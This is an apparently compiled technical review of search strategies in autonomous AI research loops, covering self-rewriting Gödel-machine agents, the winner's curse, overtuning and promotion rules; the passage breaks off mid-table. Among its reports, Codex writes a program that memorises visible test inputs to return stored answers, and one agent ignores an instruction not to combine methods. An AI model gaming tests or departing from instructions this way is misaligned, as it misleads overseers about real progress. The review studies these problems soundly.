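| AIDE | 0.178 | 0.300 | 0.056 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.151 | 0.239 | 0.062 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | 0.132 | 0.231 | 0.033 |
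| AIRA | 0.132 | 0.219 | 0.044 |

Zou and colleagues compared seven agents, including AdaptiveSearch, which they built after seeing the first results. Overall, greedy search almost tied with the best tree search, but it ranked first of the seven on the dense tasks and sixth on the sparse ones. Their explanation is that greedy search progresses quickly where small edits often help, but stalls where most edits fail, because it discards every version that doesn't immediately score higher.

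AdaptiveSearch applies this idea. It starts as autoresearch, but if its best score has risen by no more than 0.025 over the last 50 steps, it switches to running up to three branches in turn from its best candidates. The branches must begin with different kinds of idea.

### How much the rankings can bear

Each task had only three runs, and scores on some tasks varied widely between runs. On the continual-learning task with handwritten digits, the AI Scientist v2 averaged 0.349 with a standard deviation of 0.339, and its best run scored 0.727. The AI Scientist v2 and autoresearch differ by 0.001, and combining the spreads for all 18 tasks gives that difference a standard error of about 0.017, which is too large to rank the two systems on this benchmark.

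AdaptiveSearch's lead of about 0.015 is also within one standard error if its runs varied as much as the others'. By the same measure, AIDE could be as good as the two agents above it. AIRA and the AI Scientist v1 trail the leaders by about 0.06, which is too large a gap to be chance variation between runs, and OpenEvolve's gap of 0.04 is probably real too. These comparisons apply only to these 18 tasks, and another set might favour a different agent.

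The result for the nine sparse tasks depends heavily on one in which the colours of handwritten digits mislead the classifier. The AI Scientist v2 averaged 0.245 on this task, with a standard deviation of 0.182, and autoresearch averaged 0.067. The task accounts for about 60% of the gap between the two agents across the sparse tasks. Without it, autoresearch ranks fourth of the original six agents instead of fifth.

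Zou and colleagues computed the split from the agents' own runs by dividing the total improvement by the distance the code had moved from the baseline, counting only the steps that beat the baseline. The measure therefore reflects how large the gains were for a given amount of change, and a task on which few edits work can still count as dense if those few help a lot. This supports the explanation less directly than a count of successful edits would.

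After the switch, AdaptiveSearch steers its ideas partly by comparing how far it has moved from the baseline with the furthest any agent moved on the same task in the 324 earlier runs. A search on a new task wouldn't have that maximum. So AdaptiveSearch's score reflects this guidance as well as the switch, though switching when progress stalls is still a sensible rule.

Across the 324 runs, the number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried had almost no correlation with its final score (0.01). The distance its code moved from the baseline correlated weakly with a higher score (0.12), and runs that concentrated on a few directions also did slightly better. Variety for its own sake doesn't seem to help, which matters for any strategy that spends experiments on keeping its versions different.

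### Adding a population to autoresearch

Jeddi and colleagues replaced autoresearch's single incumbent with a small set of elite versions. Each elite is kept because it has the lowest loss, uses the least memory, or takes an approach unlike the others. In each round, the loop either changes one elite or performs a crossover, which adds an idea from one elite to another. The result can replace an elite if it has a lower loss, uses less memory at about the same loss, or is only slightly worse but very different.

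GEAR has three variants. In GEAR-Prompt, the agent follows these rules as written instructions. In GEAR-Fixed, a program applies them. In GEAR-Evolve, the agent can also edit that program. All three variants and the greedy search used Claude Opus 4.7, and each ran 100 five-minute experiments. The table gives the lowest loss so far, calculated from the final losses and the gains that Jeddi and colleagues report for each quarter of the search.

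| Search | Start | After 25 | After 50 | After 75 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.9980 | 0.9828 | 0.9823 | 0.9823 | 0.9823 |
| GEAR-Prompt | 0.9972 | 0.9850 | 0.9840 | 0.9814 | 0.9800 |
| GEAR-Fixed | 0.9964 | 0.9880 | 0.9852 | 0.9831 | 0.9791 |
| GEAR-Evolve | 0.9969 | 0.9917 | 0.9817 | 0.9797 | 0.9766 |

Greedy search was the better choice here for a run of 25 experiments, after which it was ahead of all three populations. It found no further improvements in the next 25, but was still ahead of two populations after 50.

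The attempts to make the model deeper help explain the difference. The greedy search rejected 9 layers at first, then succeeded with them at experiment 18. It tried 10 layers at experiments 32 and 71 and failed both times. All three populations reached at least 10 layers, by experiments 24, 32 and 38.

Combining versions helped most when a program chose the pairs. In GEAR-Prompt, the agent used the same two parents in 28 of 29 crossovers, and only 14% of the crossovers produced a new elite. In GEAR-Fixed, whose program penalises repeated pairs, 71% did. The largest late gain in GEAR-Fixed also came from a crossover. In experiment 89, the agent found a better optimizer setting while working on a version that was not the best. In experiment 90, the program had the agent add that setting to the best version, and the loss fell by 0.0021.

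These gains come from one search per variant. All four searches began with the same code, but their starting losses differ by up to 0.0016, probably because of chance in training. GEAR-Prompt's final lead over greedy search is only 0.0023. GEAR-Evolve's lead of 0.0057 is more convincing, but whole searches vary more than reruns of a single script because an early lucky idea changes the experiments that follow. Red Hat's greedy agent reached 0.972 with about twice as many experiments, so a greedy search of this script doesn't always stall near 0.982.

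### Several chains with restarts

Yang and Cao (2026) argue in *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* that a search should also get credit for finding good results early. They measure efficiency as the average of *R*(1) through *R*(*N*), where *R*(*n*) is the best score after *n* evaluations and *N* is the budget. If two searches end at the same score, the one that got there sooner rates higher on this measure.

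One study compared four fixed strategies on 12 tasks that involve making a program run faster, such as blurring an image or matching text patterns. Each strategy ran three times per task, with 500 evaluations per run. No strategy was best on every task. Beam search, which keeps the best versions from each generation and extends them all, was quickest on several tasks. Evolutionary search did best on two tasks where edits often crashed the program, because it could fall back on other members of its population. On an encryption task, greedy search improved more slowly than beam search but ended with the highest score.

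Yang and Cao use "greedy" differently from autoresearch. To keep the comparison even, they let every strategy hold 64 versions at once, so their greedy search is 64 separate chains of about eight evaluations each. Beam search grows from a single version, and its first 120 evaluations cover four generations of edits. The results therefore don't show how one long greedy chain would have performed.

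Their own method, called fluid, also runs up to 64 greedy chains but decides as it goes which one gets the next evaluation. It picks the chain *k* with the highest value of

ρₖ + *q*ₖ + ½ √(ln(*n* + 1)/(*n*ₖ + 1)),

where ρₖ is the share of the chain's last five evaluations that improved it, *q*ₖ is its best score as a fraction of the best score in any chain, *n* is the number of evaluations so far, and *n*ₖ is the number this chain has had. The last term is a bonus for chains with few attempts. Suppose the search has made 200 evaluations. A chain at 90% of the best score, with one recent improvement in five and 20 evaluations, gets 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.35. A chain at 70% of the best score, with two improvements in its only five evaluations, gets 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.47 = 1.57 and goes next.

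A chain restarts when it stops improving or keeps crashing. It can restart from a version in a shared archive instead of the original, so it doesn't have to discard the search's overall progress. Restarting also resets the chain's improvement rate to one half, so old failures don't count against it.

Fluid's efficiency, measured as a share of the best score any search reached on each task, averaged 0.780, compared with 0.718 for beam search, the best fixed strategy. Choosing the best fixed strategy for each task in hindsight would have given 0.784. The gain doesn't come from restarts alone, because fluid also starts with fewer chains so that each gets deeper early on, and it lets a chain try to repair a crashed version. Scoring these tasks also takes much less compute than a training run, and a loop limited to 100 training runs could not keep 64 chains going.

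### Archives of agents that rewrite themselves

The same choice arises when the recipe being improved is the agent's own code. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with tests. The system starts with one simple coding agent built on a frozen language model.

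1. The system picks a parent from its archive of agents. An agent's chance rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has, but it never reaches zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The resulting child attempts a set of coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

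After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the test tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two of the SWE-bench winner's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A greedy search would have discarded both and might never have found their descendants.

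Zhang and colleagues also tested the system without its archive. This version always modified the latest agent that could still edit code, and it did worse because one bad edit made later improvements harder. The result shows the danger of building on every version whatever its score. A greedy search would have gone back to the best agent after a bad edit, so the test doesn't show how much an archive adds to a loop that promotes only winners.

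In the other test, the original agent made all the edits, so the editor stayed fixed while the agents it edited could change. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, which suggests that part of the full system's progress came from agents getting better at editing. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the procedure that generates the edits fixed, and *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the idea by letting that procedure change too.

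### Good scorers and good ancestors

Choosing parents by score assumes that the best agents also have the best descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found only a weak link between the two. After each search, they compared each agent's selection score with the best score among its descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot.

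Their alternative is to judge an agent by its whole family, which they call its clade: the agent and all its descendants. The estimate is

(tasks passed by the family) / (tasks attempted by the family).

Suppose agent X passed 12 of 20 tasks and its two children passed 5 and 6 of 20. The family's success rate is 23/60, or 38%. Agent Y passed 9 of 20, but its children passed 13 and 14, so its family's rate is 36/60, or 60%. A greedy rule would choose X over Y based on their own scores, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to give Y the next child. It draws a plausible success rate at random for each family and picks the family with the highest draw, so a family with few results is still chosen occasionally.

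The family rate correlated with the best descendant's score at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues computed the rate without the branch that contained the best descendant, to avoid a circular result. Both correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the SWE-bench correlation was 0.51, compared with 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's score, so the family rate's advantage on that benchmark is much less clear.

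With 800 task attempts each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine ended at 56.7% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine at 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine had a clearer advantage in computing time, using 517 CPU-hours compared with 1,231. Part of this saving comes from deciding separately when to test an agent and when to have one write a new version, decisions that the Darwin Gödel Machine joins together. The Huxley-Gödel Machine can stop testing a poor agent after a few failures, and it can test some agents while others are writing new versions. Cambridge MLSys' *Who Evaluates the Evaluator* (2026) uses the same family score to choose agents, with a frozen evaluator doing the scoring.

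*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps this way of choosing parents but changes the information that goes into each edit. Earlier systems show the parent its record on one failed task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show it two of its own attempts on different tasks, which helps distinguish a general weakness from a one-off mistake, or show it how an agent from another branch handled the same task. In the second case, the parent writes its own version of the useful behaviour without copying the other agent's code. The comparisons need no extra tests because the records are already in the archive.

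Both systems had 200 task attempts and produced 24 new agents. On SWE-bench, both started at 68.3%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3% and the Mendel Gödel Machine 78.3%, a difference of three tasks out of 60. On Polyglot, they started at 50.8% and reached 77.9% and 93.2%, respectively, a difference of about nine tasks. The agents evolved on Polyglot also took a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, without further changes. The original agent scored 16.7%, the Huxley-Gödel descendant 13.3%, and the Mendel Gödel descendant 26.7%.

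Removing the comparison across tasks lowered the Polyglot score from 93.2% to 79.7%, and removing the comparison across branches lowered it to 74.6%. The latter score is below the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 77.9%, even though the system without the branch comparison still had one more kind of edit available. The likely reason is random variation between searches, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of the experiments limited them to few repeats. The large gain on Polyglot probably reflects a real benefit, but its size is uncertain.

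### A greedy loop around a tree search

In July 2026, Weco combined two of these strategies in AIDE², which builds on its AIDE agent. AIDE improves machine-learning programs by tree search. In AIDE², an outer loop rewrites AIDE's code, including its search rules and prompts, and tests each new version on a varied set of tasks. The technology blog Noqta reports that the outer loop keeps a version only if it beats the previous best, so the outer search is greedy while AIDE itself uses tree search. According to AI Engineer, the comparisons use fixed evaluation budgets, so a new version can't win just by running more experiments.

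Over eight days and 100 outer steps, AIDE² found seven successively better versions of AIDE. Each step took about two hours on average, even though the inner agents used Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model than the Claude Opus 4.7 that ran the outer loop. When each step takes this long, it makes sense to build every attempt on the strongest version so far. But the outer loop also discards any version with a mediocre score, including those that the Huxley-Gödel Machine might have chosen to build on after evaluating a few versions derived from them.

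## Checking that the winner is really better

Every search strategy uses scores to decide what to build on, and every score depends partly on luck in the training seed and the choice of test questions. A loop that picks the highest of many scores tends to pick a lucky candidate, so the winning score overstates how good the winner is, an effect called the winner's curse.

### The winner's curse in numbers

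Suppose a round tests 20 candidates that are all exactly as good as the incumbent, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The average score will be about right, but the highest will typically be 0.93 points too high. If the noise is normally distributed and independent between candidates, the expected overstatement for *K* candidates is σ × κ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and κ is the average maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution.

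| Candidates (*K*) | κ | Overstatement when σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 1.37 |

The total measured gain over several rounds depends on how the loop scores the incumbent. If the loop rescores the incumbent each round, the incumbent's earlier luck disappears, and the best of the 20 new candidates again looks 0.93 points better. Adding up the gains from ten such rounds gives about 9.3 points of apparent progress, although the model is no better than at the start.

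If the loop instead keeps the incumbent's winning score as the record to beat, the false gains don't add up this way. After ten rounds, the record is the best of 200 scores, about 1.4 points too high. But this inflated record blocks real improvements. A candidate that is truly 0.5 points better has about a 4% chance of beating it in one run, compared with 76% against a fresh score for the incumbent. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, call this possible effect lock-in.

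In a real loop some candidates are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. On average, the genuine share of its lead over the other candidates in the round is

*s*² / (*s*² + σ²),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality. If *s* and σ are both 0.5, the best of 20 appears to lead the average candidate by 1.32 points, and half of that is real. If *s* is only 0.1, the winner appears to lead by 0.95 points, and only 4% of that is real. Late in a search, when most edits make little difference, a loop is usually closer to the second case.

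Hu and Tang measured this in loops where small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent. With 16 test questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead was real, depending on the model and task. In complete runs that reused the same 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

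The false gains were especially misleading when the loop started from good instructions. On TREC, a test of sorting questions by the kind of answer they need, loops that started this way with 16 questions reported a gain of 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points.

A lower score on re-testing can have causes other than the winner's curse. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a search for reward functions using CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, and random search. The best CMA-ES candidate scored 0.707 and the best random one 0.610. On ten fresh seeds per task, all three CMA-ES finalists scored lower and all three random finalists scored higher, which left random search ahead, 0.632 to 0.596. The winner's curse can explain the falls but not the rises, so the change of seeds probably affected the scores as well.

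### Overtuning

A search can also discard a good incumbent for a worse one. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied this in searches over settings such as the learning rate. They define overtuning after *t* trials as

test(λ\*ₜ) − min test(λ\*ᵢ), with the minimum over *i* ≤ *t*,

where λ\*ₜ is the incumbent after *t* trials and test(λ) is the error of setting λ on new data. It measures how much worse the current incumbent is than the best incumbent so far. To compare different tasks, they divide it by the largest improvement available from any incumbent,

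test(λ\*₁) − min test(λ\*ᵢ).

Suppose the first setting has a test error of 20%, a later incumbent reaches 16%, and the search ends with one at 17%. The search has lost a quarter of the possible improvement, so relative overtuning is 0.25. If it ends at 21%, relative overtuning is 1.25. Any value above 1 means the final setting is worse than the first.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven public collections of tuning runs. They found no overtuning in about 60% of runs, and relative overtuning below 0.1 in about 70%. In about 10%, the selected setting was worse than the default or the first one tried. These figures leave out the 38.5% of runs in which the test score never improved by at least 0.001, because dividing by such a small improvement gives unstable results. Some of those runs may have ended worse than they began, so the 10% doesn't measure how often tuning does harm overall.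 Overtuning also varied widely between collections, from almost none in one to more than half of runs in two others.

To find out what affects the risk, they analysed 14,400 random searches of 500 settings each. The odds of overtuning were about five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, as for Elastic Net, a simple linear one. Longer searches raised the odds, though the effect levelled off. Using 5,000 examples instead of 500 roughly halved the odds.

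Five-fold cross-validation splits the data into five parts and uses each part once as the validation set. Repeating this five times with new splits also cut the odds of overtuning by 38% compared with a single split, but it takes 25 training runs per setting instead of one. Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of past scores to choose the next setting, overtuned slightly more often than random search, but when it did, the overtuning was about a quarter smaller.

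Research agents show a similar gap between validation and test scores. On MLE-bench, a benchmark built from data-science competitions, earlier experiments found that choosing the final entry by its test score would have raised the share of runs winning a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the earlier decline in long searches mainly to noisy evaluation, not to memorising the validation data. Agents had reported their own scores, sometimes with bugs, and candidates had used different random splits.

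AIRA2 fixes its data splits before the search, using 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% to choose the final candidate. It scores every candidate outside the agent's workspace. Its average percentile rank against human competitors rose from 81.5% after 24 hours to 83.1% after 72 hours, so extra search time no longer made its results worse.

### Promotion rules and their costs

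A promotion rule can err by promoting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent or by rejecting one that is better. The table shows how often each rule promotes a single candidate if the noise in each run has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the loop scores the incumbent again.

| Rule | Training runs | No real gain | Real gain of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run each, any gain | 2 | 50% | 76% |
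| One run each, gain of at least 1 | 2 | 8% | 24% |
| Four runs each, any gain | 8 | 50% | 92% |
| Four runs each, gain of at least 0.5 | 8 | 8% | 50% |
| Sixteen runs each, gain of at least 0.25 | 32 | 8% | 92% |

Averaging over several seeds reduces the noise, but halving it takes four times as many runs. If any positive gain is enough to pass, half of all useless edits will still pass, however many seeds are used. Requiring a minimum gain stops most of them, but with only one run per version it also stops most real improvements. Stopping most useless edits while keeping most real improvements takes 16 times as many runs as the simplest rule, and even then about 16 of 200 useless edits would pass.

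Rescoring the incumbent alongside the candidate replaces a recorded score that may have been lucky, and lets both run on the same machine with the same questions. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026), on a loop that trains robots, reports a simulation of its promotion rule in which an incumbent with a recorded success rate of 63% had a true rate of 56.5%. In another run, two checkpoints had recorded rates of 48% and 53%, but both scored 46.0% on fresh seeds. The loop also has to count every run, because an agent may otherwise re-run an unchanged method until it gets a lucky score.

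*ScienceClaw* (2026) calculates how a minimum gain affects which candidates pass in a loop with very few tests. Suppose there are two test episodes, and a useless candidate has a 10% chance of improving each one and a 10% chance of worsening it. A rule that accepts any overall improvement promotes this candidate 17% of the time, and requiring an improvement on both episodes cuts this to 1%. But the stricter rule also rejects more good candidates. One with a 50% chance of improving each episode and a 10% chance of worsening it passes only 25% of the time instead of 65%.

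The right minimum depends on how good the proposals usually are. If candidates' true gains have an average of μ and a standard deviation of *s*, and the noise in a measured gain has a standard deviation of *e*, the best threshold for a single decision is

−μ × *e*² / *s*².

If the average proposal makes the model 1 point worse and both *s* and *e* are 0.5, the candidate should appear at least 1 point better. If *s* is 1, a quarter of a point is enough, because a high score is then more likely to reflect a real difference. The formula assumes independent noise, and estimating μ and *s* well requires a separate pilot study.

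Spending extra runs only on doubtful cases saves compute. In *AutoScientists* (2026), teams of agents promote a candidate immediately if its gain is more than twice the standard deviation between runs of the same code. A smaller gain has to hold up on a second seed. If the incumbent's true score were known and a second positive result counted as confirmation, this rule would let through about 26% of useless edits, compared with 50% if one positive result were enough. The teams estimate the standard deviation from only five pairs of runs, so their estimate is typically off by about 30%.

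Racing applies the same idea to many candidates. The loop gives each one a few runs, drops those that are clearly behind, and gives the rest more. For example, it could run 20 candidates once, the best five another three times, and the best two another 12 times. That takes 59 runs, compared with 320 for running all 20 candidates 16 times. The final comparison should use only the last 12 runs of each finalist, since both reached the final partly through lucky early scores.

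Checking results repeatedly also makes false promotions more likely. If a loop tests after every 100 robot episodes and stops as soon as the difference looks significant, each test is another chance for random variation to look like an improvement. In the simulations for *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, a test meant to have a 5% false promotion rate had a 16% rate.

*PACE* (2026) introduces a test that a loop can stop at any time. The test starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets half of what it has on the candidate each time only one of the two versions answers a question correctly. If the candidate is no better, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, so the loop can promote the candidate at that point. Even a perfect candidate needs eight wins to reach 20 units. The 5% limit applies to each candidate, not to the whole run, so 200 candidates that are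 no better could produce up to ten false promotions on average.

### Do stricter rules give better models?

Hu and Tang tested several stricter rules over complete runs, and none reliably beat promoting any apparent gain. With 16 questions, a rule calibrated on pilot runs ended 2.1 points behind on average. A rule of choosing a winner on half the questions and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points behind. Chance could explain either gap, but there is no sign of a benefit.

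A standard significance test did much worse on TREC, ending 7.4 points behind for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger. With 16 questions, a candidate has to answer at least five more correctly than the incumbent to pass at the 5% level, so the test rejects most of the useful rewrites. Using 256 questions and promoting any gain raised the smaller model's real improvement on TREC from 13.7 points to 24.2, but made no clear difference in mathematics. These loops rewrote instructions, and the first rewrite often brings most of the gain. A loop that makes hundreds of small training changes might benefit more from strict rules.

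The results suggest that a loop can promote candidates freely as long as somebody measures its progress separately. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) does this by replacing the incumbent with a candidate that succeeds in three more validation episodes without having more unsafe ones, and drawing all conclusions about progress from held-out tasks. About 28% of useless candidates would pass this validation test.

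Hu and Tang scored the starting instructions and the final ones on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This check took only 128 evaluations, a tenth of the search budget, and removed the average bias from the reported gain. The typical error in a single run fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to confirm a gain of two or three points.

Promoting changes freely works less well when there is little room for improvement. In one run described in *Regimes* (2026), a loop started from a high score and promoted five changes in a row, even though it checked each one on separate data. A rule that stopped the search when gains levelled off would have ended it several promotions earlier, at its best result.

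### Reusing one test set

Fresh test questions are often scarce, so loops score hundreds of candidates on the same ones. Rerunning with new seeds doesn't remove the resulting bias, because a candidate that happens to suit those questions will suit them again.

In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt show how someone can raise their score in a machine-learning competition without building a better model. They submit random yes-or-no answers many times, keep the submissions that score above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. With 400 submissions and 4,000 hidden answers, the combined entry would score about 57%, but only 50% on new questions.

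Their remedy, the Ladder mechanism, limits what each submission reveals:

1. The organiser measures the submission's error on the hidden answers.
2. If the error is lower than the best so far by more than a fixed step η, the organiser announces it, rounded to a multiple of η, and it becomes the new best.
3. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the old best and reveals nothing else about the submission.

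With a step of 0.01, the best error can improve only about 100 times, no matter how many submissions arrive, so a competitor has little to exploit. With *k* submissions and *n* hidden answers, the error in the announced best score is at most of order (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). Under an ordinary leaderboard, the attack can produce an error of order √(*k*/*n*), which grows much faster with *k*. The guarantee is still loose, since with 200 submissions and 10,000 answers the bound is about 11 percentage points, ignoring constant factors.

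A practical version compares the two entries question by question and announces a new best if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference, so it needs no fixed step. Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, and the ranking barely changed. Competitors had overfitted little, so the trial shows that the mechanism does little harm to a ranking with little overfitting. The evidence that it resists overfitting comes from the simulated attack.

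The Ladder suits greedy search, which depends only on whether a candidate beat the incumbent, but not archive search, which also requires scores for weaker versions. It protects only against the effects of reusing the questions, so it can still report a new best when the candidate's score depends on a lucky training seed.

### AlphaGo Zero's 55% gate

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best network so far, and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. The best network generated the games that later networks learned from.

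With 400 games, the standard error of the win rate is 2.5 percentage points, so a network of equal strength had about a 2% chance of passing. Over 20 such networks, the chance that at least one passed was about one in three. The gate also rejected most small improvements. A network that would win 52% of games in the long run passed only about one time in ten. The gate compared each new network only with the current best, while some other systems test a new version against all earlier ones.

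Its successor, AlphaZero, had no gate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that trained continually, with the latest version always generating the games. In 100 games of Go, AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 to 40. The match shows that self-play can work very well without a gate, but not that removing the gate helped, because the two systems also differed in other ways, including their search settings and use of the board's symmetry.

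One likely reason is that a weak network did little lasting harm. Even in AlphaGo Zero, training continued from the latest weights whether or not they passed the gate, and each network learned from the last 500,000 games. A weak network could add poor games to that set, but later training could correct the damage. But a useless edit to a training script stays there until someone removes it, so a loop like autoresearch has more reason to check its winners.

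### Winners outside the search

A final test on held-out data gives an unbiased score for the winner, but the search can't use that data, and the data can give an unbiased score for only one search. If an engineer sees a poor result, changes the recipe and tests again on the same data, that data has become part of the search.

Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, ran this kind of test at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Shin adapted autoresearch to combine 23 professional forecasts of euro-area economic growth. The agent, Claude Code, tried to lower the forecast error for 2000 to 2016 by editing a single script. Shin ran three separate searches, totaling 661 experiments, and collected the data for 2017 to 2025 only after all three searches had finished.

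The table gives each rule's error as a fraction of the error from simply averaging the forecasts, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

| Forecasting rule | Search period | 2017–2025 | 2017–2025 without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Search 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Search 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |
| Best earlier method in the search period | 0.916 | 0.974 | 1.020 |

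On the later data, two of the three rules still beat the simple average, but with smaller leads. The second rule's lead fell from 49% to 19%. Leaving out the pandemic year, the first rule kept nearly all of its lead, so overfitting may not explain its decline. The third rule had looked better than the first during the search but did worse than the simple average afterwards. Late in that search, the agent started blending in another forecasting method, although its instructions told it not to combine methods. An intermediate version without the blend scored 1.020 on the later data, better than the final version's 1.089.

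The later data covers only 36 quarters, and neither of the two successful rules beat the average by a statistically significant amount. When Shin rebuilt the data from current sources, the third rule's result changed from 1.089 to 0.962, though it was still poor when 2020 was excluded. The second rule did best in every version of the test. But the language model may have learned about the years after 2016 during training, so even this test may not be fully independent.

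A held-out test can also check abilities that the search score misses. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database or a compiler. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features as a real user would. The paper compared AIDE's tree search, autoresearch's greedy search, and a linear search that always continues from the latest version.

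Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, and no search strategy consistently did best on the hidden ones. With Claude Code, hidden scores were 43 to 48 percentage points lower than visible scores under all three search strategies. With OpenAI's Codex, tree search had the best hidden score, and greedy search had the largest gap between visible and hidden scores. With the open-source agent OpenCode, tree search had the largest gap. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap.

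Most of the gap between visible and hidden test scores came from features that worked separately but failed when combined. Zhao and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the gap doesn't prove that an agent tried to cheat, because the hidden tests may have been harder. Adding tests of combined features to the visible set reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 on a database task but increased it by 25 points on a compiler task.

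During one tree search, Codex wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It also wrote a program that plainly cheated by recognising the visible test inputs and returning stored answers. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search chose it. Running it again with new seeds would have confirmed the 97%, which was accurate for the visible tests but didn't measure whether the program could compile anything else.

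## Working out which change produced the gain

A held-out test can confirm that a loop's final recipe beats the original, but it measures only the combined gain from all the changes. Attribution means dividing that gain among the changes. A team needs it to decide which changes to carry over to a larger model and which to delete because they complicate the code for little benefit.

An engineer can measure what a change contributes by adding it alone to the frozen reference, by adding it to the incumbent at the time, or by removing it from the final recipe. Researchers call the removal test an ablation, though many now use the word for any test of a single change.

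### One gain, divided several ways

Suppose change A alone raises the frozen reference's score by 2 points and change B alone raises it by 1, but the two together raise it by only 2.2. The interaction is the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects:

2.2 − (2 + 1) = −0.8.

A negative interaction usually means the effects of the changes partly overlap. The credit for each change then depends on how the engineer measures it.

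| Measurement | Credit to A | Credit to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone, against the frozen reference | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| On top of the incumbent, A adopted first | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| On top of the incumbent, B adopted first | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Removal from the final recipe | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Shapley average over both orders | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 |

A chaining loop credits B with 0.2 points if the agent tried A first, and with 1 point if it tried B first. The same problem arises in the models that banks use for stress tests and loan-loss estimates. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) explains that any single order divides the whole difference exactly, but the shares generally depend on the order. *Concorde* (2025), a paper on predicting processor speed, gives the example of shrinking a chip's caches and its load queue, which holds pending reads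 from memory. If the engineer shrinks the queue first, that change seems to do almost nothing, and nearly all the slowdown is attributed to the caches. If the engineer shrinks the caches first, the attribution shifts to the queue.

The right measure depends on the decision. Someone simplifying the final recipe should look at the effect of removing each change, and deleting B loses only 0.2 points. If they still use the original recipe and have time for one change, they should compare the gain from A alone with the gain from B alone.

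Figures from removal tests are reliable only for one deletion at a time. If two changes each add 2 points alone and only 2 points together, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, but removing both loses the whole gain. *ModelLens* (2026), which describes a system that recommends models for a task, reports a milder case. A model's name and its description each helped considerably alone but added much less in combination, and removal tests did not show this overlap.

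### Shapley credit

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint gain that doesn't depend on any one order. Each change gets the average of what it adds over all possible orders. For *k* changes, the credit for change *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! × (*k* − |*S*| − 1)! / *k*!] × [*v*(*S* + *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every set *S* of the other changes, |*S*| is the number of changes in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the score of the recipe with those changes. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the changes in *S* come before *i*. With two changes, each order counts for half, so A gets (2 + 1.2)/2 = 1.6 and B gets (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. These always sum to the full gain.

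With two changes, the Shapley value splits the interaction equally, so it credits A and B with 0.4 less than their separate effects. The equal split is a convention, and no experiment could show that half of the overlap belongs to B. Researchers often explain a tuned configuration by switching settings from their default to their tuned values one at a time, in a single order. *HyperSHAP* (2025) instead applies the Shapley value to training settings, using every subset of them.

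### The cost of testing every combination

Computing exact Shapley values requires a score for every combination of changes, which statisticians call a full factorial design. Each change is either included or left out, so *k* changes make 2ᵏ recipes.

| Changes | Reference, final recipe and each change alone | Reference, each change alone and each pair | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
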